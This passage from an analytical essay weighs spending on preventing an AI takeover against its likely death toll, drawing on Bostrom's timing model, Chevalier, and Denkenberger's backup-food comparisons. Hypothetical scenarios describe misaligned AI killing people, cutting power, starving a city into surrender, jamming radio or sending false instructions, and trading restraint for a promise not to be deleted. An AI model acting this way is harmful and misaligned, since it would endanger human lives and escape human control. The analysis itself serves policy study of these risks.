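The 15.8% looks far too high on Jones's own assumptions. One is that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of the 1% risk, which would be worth $25,000 per person but cost about $85,000. The March 2025 version of the model seems to count a decade of spending at the cost of a single year. Shulman and Thornley conclude that spending is worthwhile because they assume it is nearly thirty times as effective. They expect $400 billion, about 1.4% of a year's GDP, to reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Whether large spending is worthwhile therefore depends at least as much on its effectiveness as on the toll.

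The economist Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, questions whether governments would pay anything like these amounts. Estimates of the value of a statistical life come from choices such as spending on car safety, where the buyer gets most of the protection and human extinction is not at stake. Chevalier compares this with asteroid defence, on which the United States has spent at most about $3 billion in a decade. By a rough calculation, that spending lowered the ten-year chance of an impact that would wipe out the US population by 1.2 in 100,000, which works out at about $0.75 million per American life. At that price, the figure in the table's 25% row would fall from $610 billion to about $32 billion.

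Asteroid spending is evidence of what governments do, and Chevalier accepts that Jones's approach could still be right about what they should do. Part of the problem is that when one country prevents a global disaster, it protects all the others for free, so each country has a reason to leave the work to others.

### Does it matter whether the toll is 25% or 90%?

Greenblatt writes in his Redwood Research notes that people should probably act much the same whether a takeover kills 25% of people on average or 90%. Christiano said in 2023 that he hadn't thought much about the exact odds, partly because he finds the chance of billions of deaths unacceptably high whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%.

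The size of the toll usually makes little difference to the case for acting now. Prevention is 3.6 times as valuable if the toll is 90% as it is if the toll is 25%, so any measure worth more than 3.6 times its cost at the higher toll is still worth doing at the lower one. Someone choosing between two ways to prevent a takeover can ignore the toll, because it multiplies the value of both by the same amount. The toll matters when they compare prevention with something else, such as malaria nets or a stockpile of masks.

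Christiano's other reason is that he wants humanity to build a flourishing civilisation, not just survive. Someone who counts only present deaths can't use that reason, so for them the argument fails if the toll is close to zero. A toll of 1% instead of 25% makes prevention 25 times less valuable to them, which is enough to make many programmes no longer worthwhile.

An accurate estimate of the toll may also matter even if it changes no plans. A participant in the same 2023 discussion argued that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Telling people they will almost certainly die, if the real chance is closer to half, would mislead them about what they care about most.

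### What if faster AI would save lives?

About 170,000 people die every day, or around 62 million a year, mostly from disease and ageing. If a well-behaved superintelligence could prevent nearly all of these deaths, each year of delay would lead to up to 62 million deaths. To prevent as many deaths as it caused, a one-year delay would have to lower the chance of a takeover by 0.8 percentage points if a takeover would kill 90% of people, or by 3 points if it would kill 25%. If a takeover would kill 1%, the delay would have to lower the chance by 76 points, which is impossible when the chance is only 10%.

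That probably overstates the harm of waiting, since new treatments take time to test and distribute. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths in its first year, each of these thresholds would be a tenth as high.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examines this trade-off in more detail. He too considers only people who already exist, but he counts years of life rather than deaths. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live another 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it raises life expectancy if

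(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%.

One reader objected that the same calculation would justify killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows only what raises life expectancy, not what is acceptable. His more elaborate models allow for people caring less about distant years and for safety improving with time. Under these models, it is often best to build superintelligence quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it fully, though Bostrom says the models don't support any particular policy by themselves.

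#### What happens to the survivors?

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model could instead stand for the expected share of people killed. He also suggests that people might tolerate even a 100% chance of misaligned superintelligence, since it is far from certain that everyone would die. This makes the toll very important, as his formula for the best time to launch shows:

years to wait = ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)] ÷ r.

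Here p is the risk today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 50% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, so that r is about 0.105. If a takeover kills everyone, the best wait is

ln(0.5 × 0.130 ÷ 0.0243) ÷ 0.105 ≈ 9.4 years.

If the takeover kills a quarter of people, the expected share killed is 12.5%. The expression in brackets is then below 1, so the formula implies launching immediately.

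But this assumes that everyone who survives a takeover gets 1,400 years of life. A misaligned AI might give them no new medicine. If they had only their ordinary 40 years left, each would lose 1,360 of the years a successful launch would have given them, almost as many as the dead would lose. The best wait is then about nine years again, even though three-quarters of people survive the takeover. On Bostrom's assumptions, a low toll is a good reason to hurry only if the AI also gives the survivors much longer lives.

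### Reducing the toll without preventing a takeover

Some measures would save lives even if an AI won. If the chance of a takeover is 10%, a measure that lowers the struggle's toll from 25% to 24% of humanity would prevent 8.2 million expected deaths in the struggle. By Greenblatt's other guesses, about a third of those people would die later anyway, mostly from industrial expansion, so the measure would save about 5.4 million. Lowering the chance of a takeover by 0.13 percentage points would save about as many.

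The case for **pandemic defences** is the strongest because they would be useful even without a takeover. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad seem to happen about once a century. Shulman and Thornley calculate that lowering the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth up to $32 billion a year. The biological measures they list would cost slightly less than that. These include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and a network that checks wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens.

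**Backup food and power** would mainly prevent side-effect deaths. An AI that cut the power to confuse an army wouldn't care if a village had hand pumps, but one that was starving a city into surrender would have a reason to destroy the city's pumps. Denkenberger and colleagues cite a cost of roughly $20 billion to protect the American grid itself against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses, and estimate around $100 billion for the world. Protection against cyberattacks, which seem a more likely weapon for an AI, would cost more.

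**Deals with AIs** might prevent a takeover, since an AI that expects a decent reward has less reason to risk a war. Greenblatt thinks impatient AIs would accept deals more readily, because much of what they want would lose its value while they fought. A narrower deal could reduce the deaths if war broke out anyway. An AI might agree to leave hospitals and waterworks alone in exchange for a promise not to delete it if it lost. The problem Goldstein describes would remain, as neither side could easily trust the other to keep its word after winning.

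**Early surrender** could save the most lives in some cases and none in others. In the invented epidemic above, a government that surrendered after four weeks instead of eight would save over nine million people. Governments could decide in advance who may surrender if the leaders are dead, and what evidence they would need that a cure works. But surrender gives up humanity's control of its future, and only delays the deaths if the AI later makes the planet unliveable. A government known to be ready to surrender would also be a more attractive target for threats.

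### Backup plans compared with AI safety

Denkenberger and colleagues compared preparing for a loss of industry with spending more on AI safety. The preparations are cheap, at around $30 million to $50 million. They include government plans, instructions for making hand tools and growing food without industry, and a $5 million shortwave radio network. Ten large stations would send messages across oceans to 4,000 receivers, each with a laptop and a printer. Without a vehicle, 80% of the world's people could reach a receiver within a day.

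They built two models. The first relies mainly on Denkenberger's judgements and a poll of people at a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. The second uses estimates by co-author Anders Sandberg. On average, the yearly chance of a global loss of industry is 0.3% in the first model and 0.09% in the second. The models differ most in how much the preparations would help. Preparations prevent 40% of the long-term damage from a global loss in the first model and 3% in the second.

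The table shows how likely preparation is to do more good per dollar than additional AI safety work, and the ratio between their average benefits:

| Money spent on preparation | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar in 2021 | Over 99% likely, 5,000 times the benefit | 99% likely, 20 times the benefit |
| Average of the whole budget | 95% likely, 100 times | 76% likely, 0.2 times |
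| The last dollar | 88% likely, 20 times | 50% likely, 0.05 times |

An option can be 76% likely to do more good than AI safety work and still do less good on average, because AI safety work has a small chance of doing an enormous amount of good.

The result for the first dollars is fairly robust, because AI safety work came out ahead only when Denkenberger and colleagues set seven inputs in the first model, or four in the second, to pessimistic values at the same time. For the last dollar, the two models' estimates differ by a factor of 400, so they provide little guidance on how large the budget should be.

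The comparison is also limited because it measures benefits to the long-term future, not lives saved today. For present lives, the researchers estimate that AI safety work costs between $16 and $12,000 per expected life saved, and they leave the same calculation for loss of industry to future work. Even $12,000 is less than a thousandth of the official American value of a life. The comparison also assumes that the world will spend $3 billion on AI safety, and it predates today's AI systems.

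The models don't include an AI that jams the radio network or uses it to send false instructions, so the preparations might be much less effective in a takeover. Two of the four authors had also published on AI safety. But Denkenberger co-founded ALLFED, which promotes the preparations, and the conference audience had just heard a presentation about them.

The whole preparation budget is less than 2% of the $3 billion, so a funder could pay for it with little effect on AI safety work.

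### Could preparation make a takeover more likely?

Governments might put less effort into preventing a takeover if they thought most people would survive it. This would be an example of moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risks when they have protection. Denkenberger and colleagues raise a similar worry, that people with a backup plan might do less to protect the power grid. But they note that a backup plan could also reduce the danger, since terrorists who want to destroy civilisation might not bother to attack if they knew it would survive. Their first model allows these effects to make the preparations up to about 3% more or less effective, and their second ignores them, but neither choice is based on data.

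Preparing for an attack could also make an AI more or less likely to launch one. Masks and vaccines might deter it, as Buterin hopes. But an AI that still needs human workers has a reason to avoid causing a famine or a long blackout, and good backup systems would weaken that reason by keeping its workers alive. This concern applies mainly to food and power, because backups there limit the damage an attack does to everyone, including the AI, whereas defences against disease make the AI's weapon less useful.

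The earlier figures suggest that even small effects of this kind could cancel the benefit. With Greenblatt's other guesses unchanged, preparations that lowered the struggle's toll from 25% to 20% would lead to more deaths on average if they raised the chance of a takeover from 10% to more than about 10.7%. A public stockpile of masks seems unlikely to raise the chance that much, but a government that relaxed its controls on AI because it had a stockpile could easily do so.

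Governments may also pay for preparation even if they won't pay to make the whole world's AI safer. Masks, stored food and hand pumps mostly protect the country that buys them, so the free-riding that Chevalier describes is a smaller problem for them.
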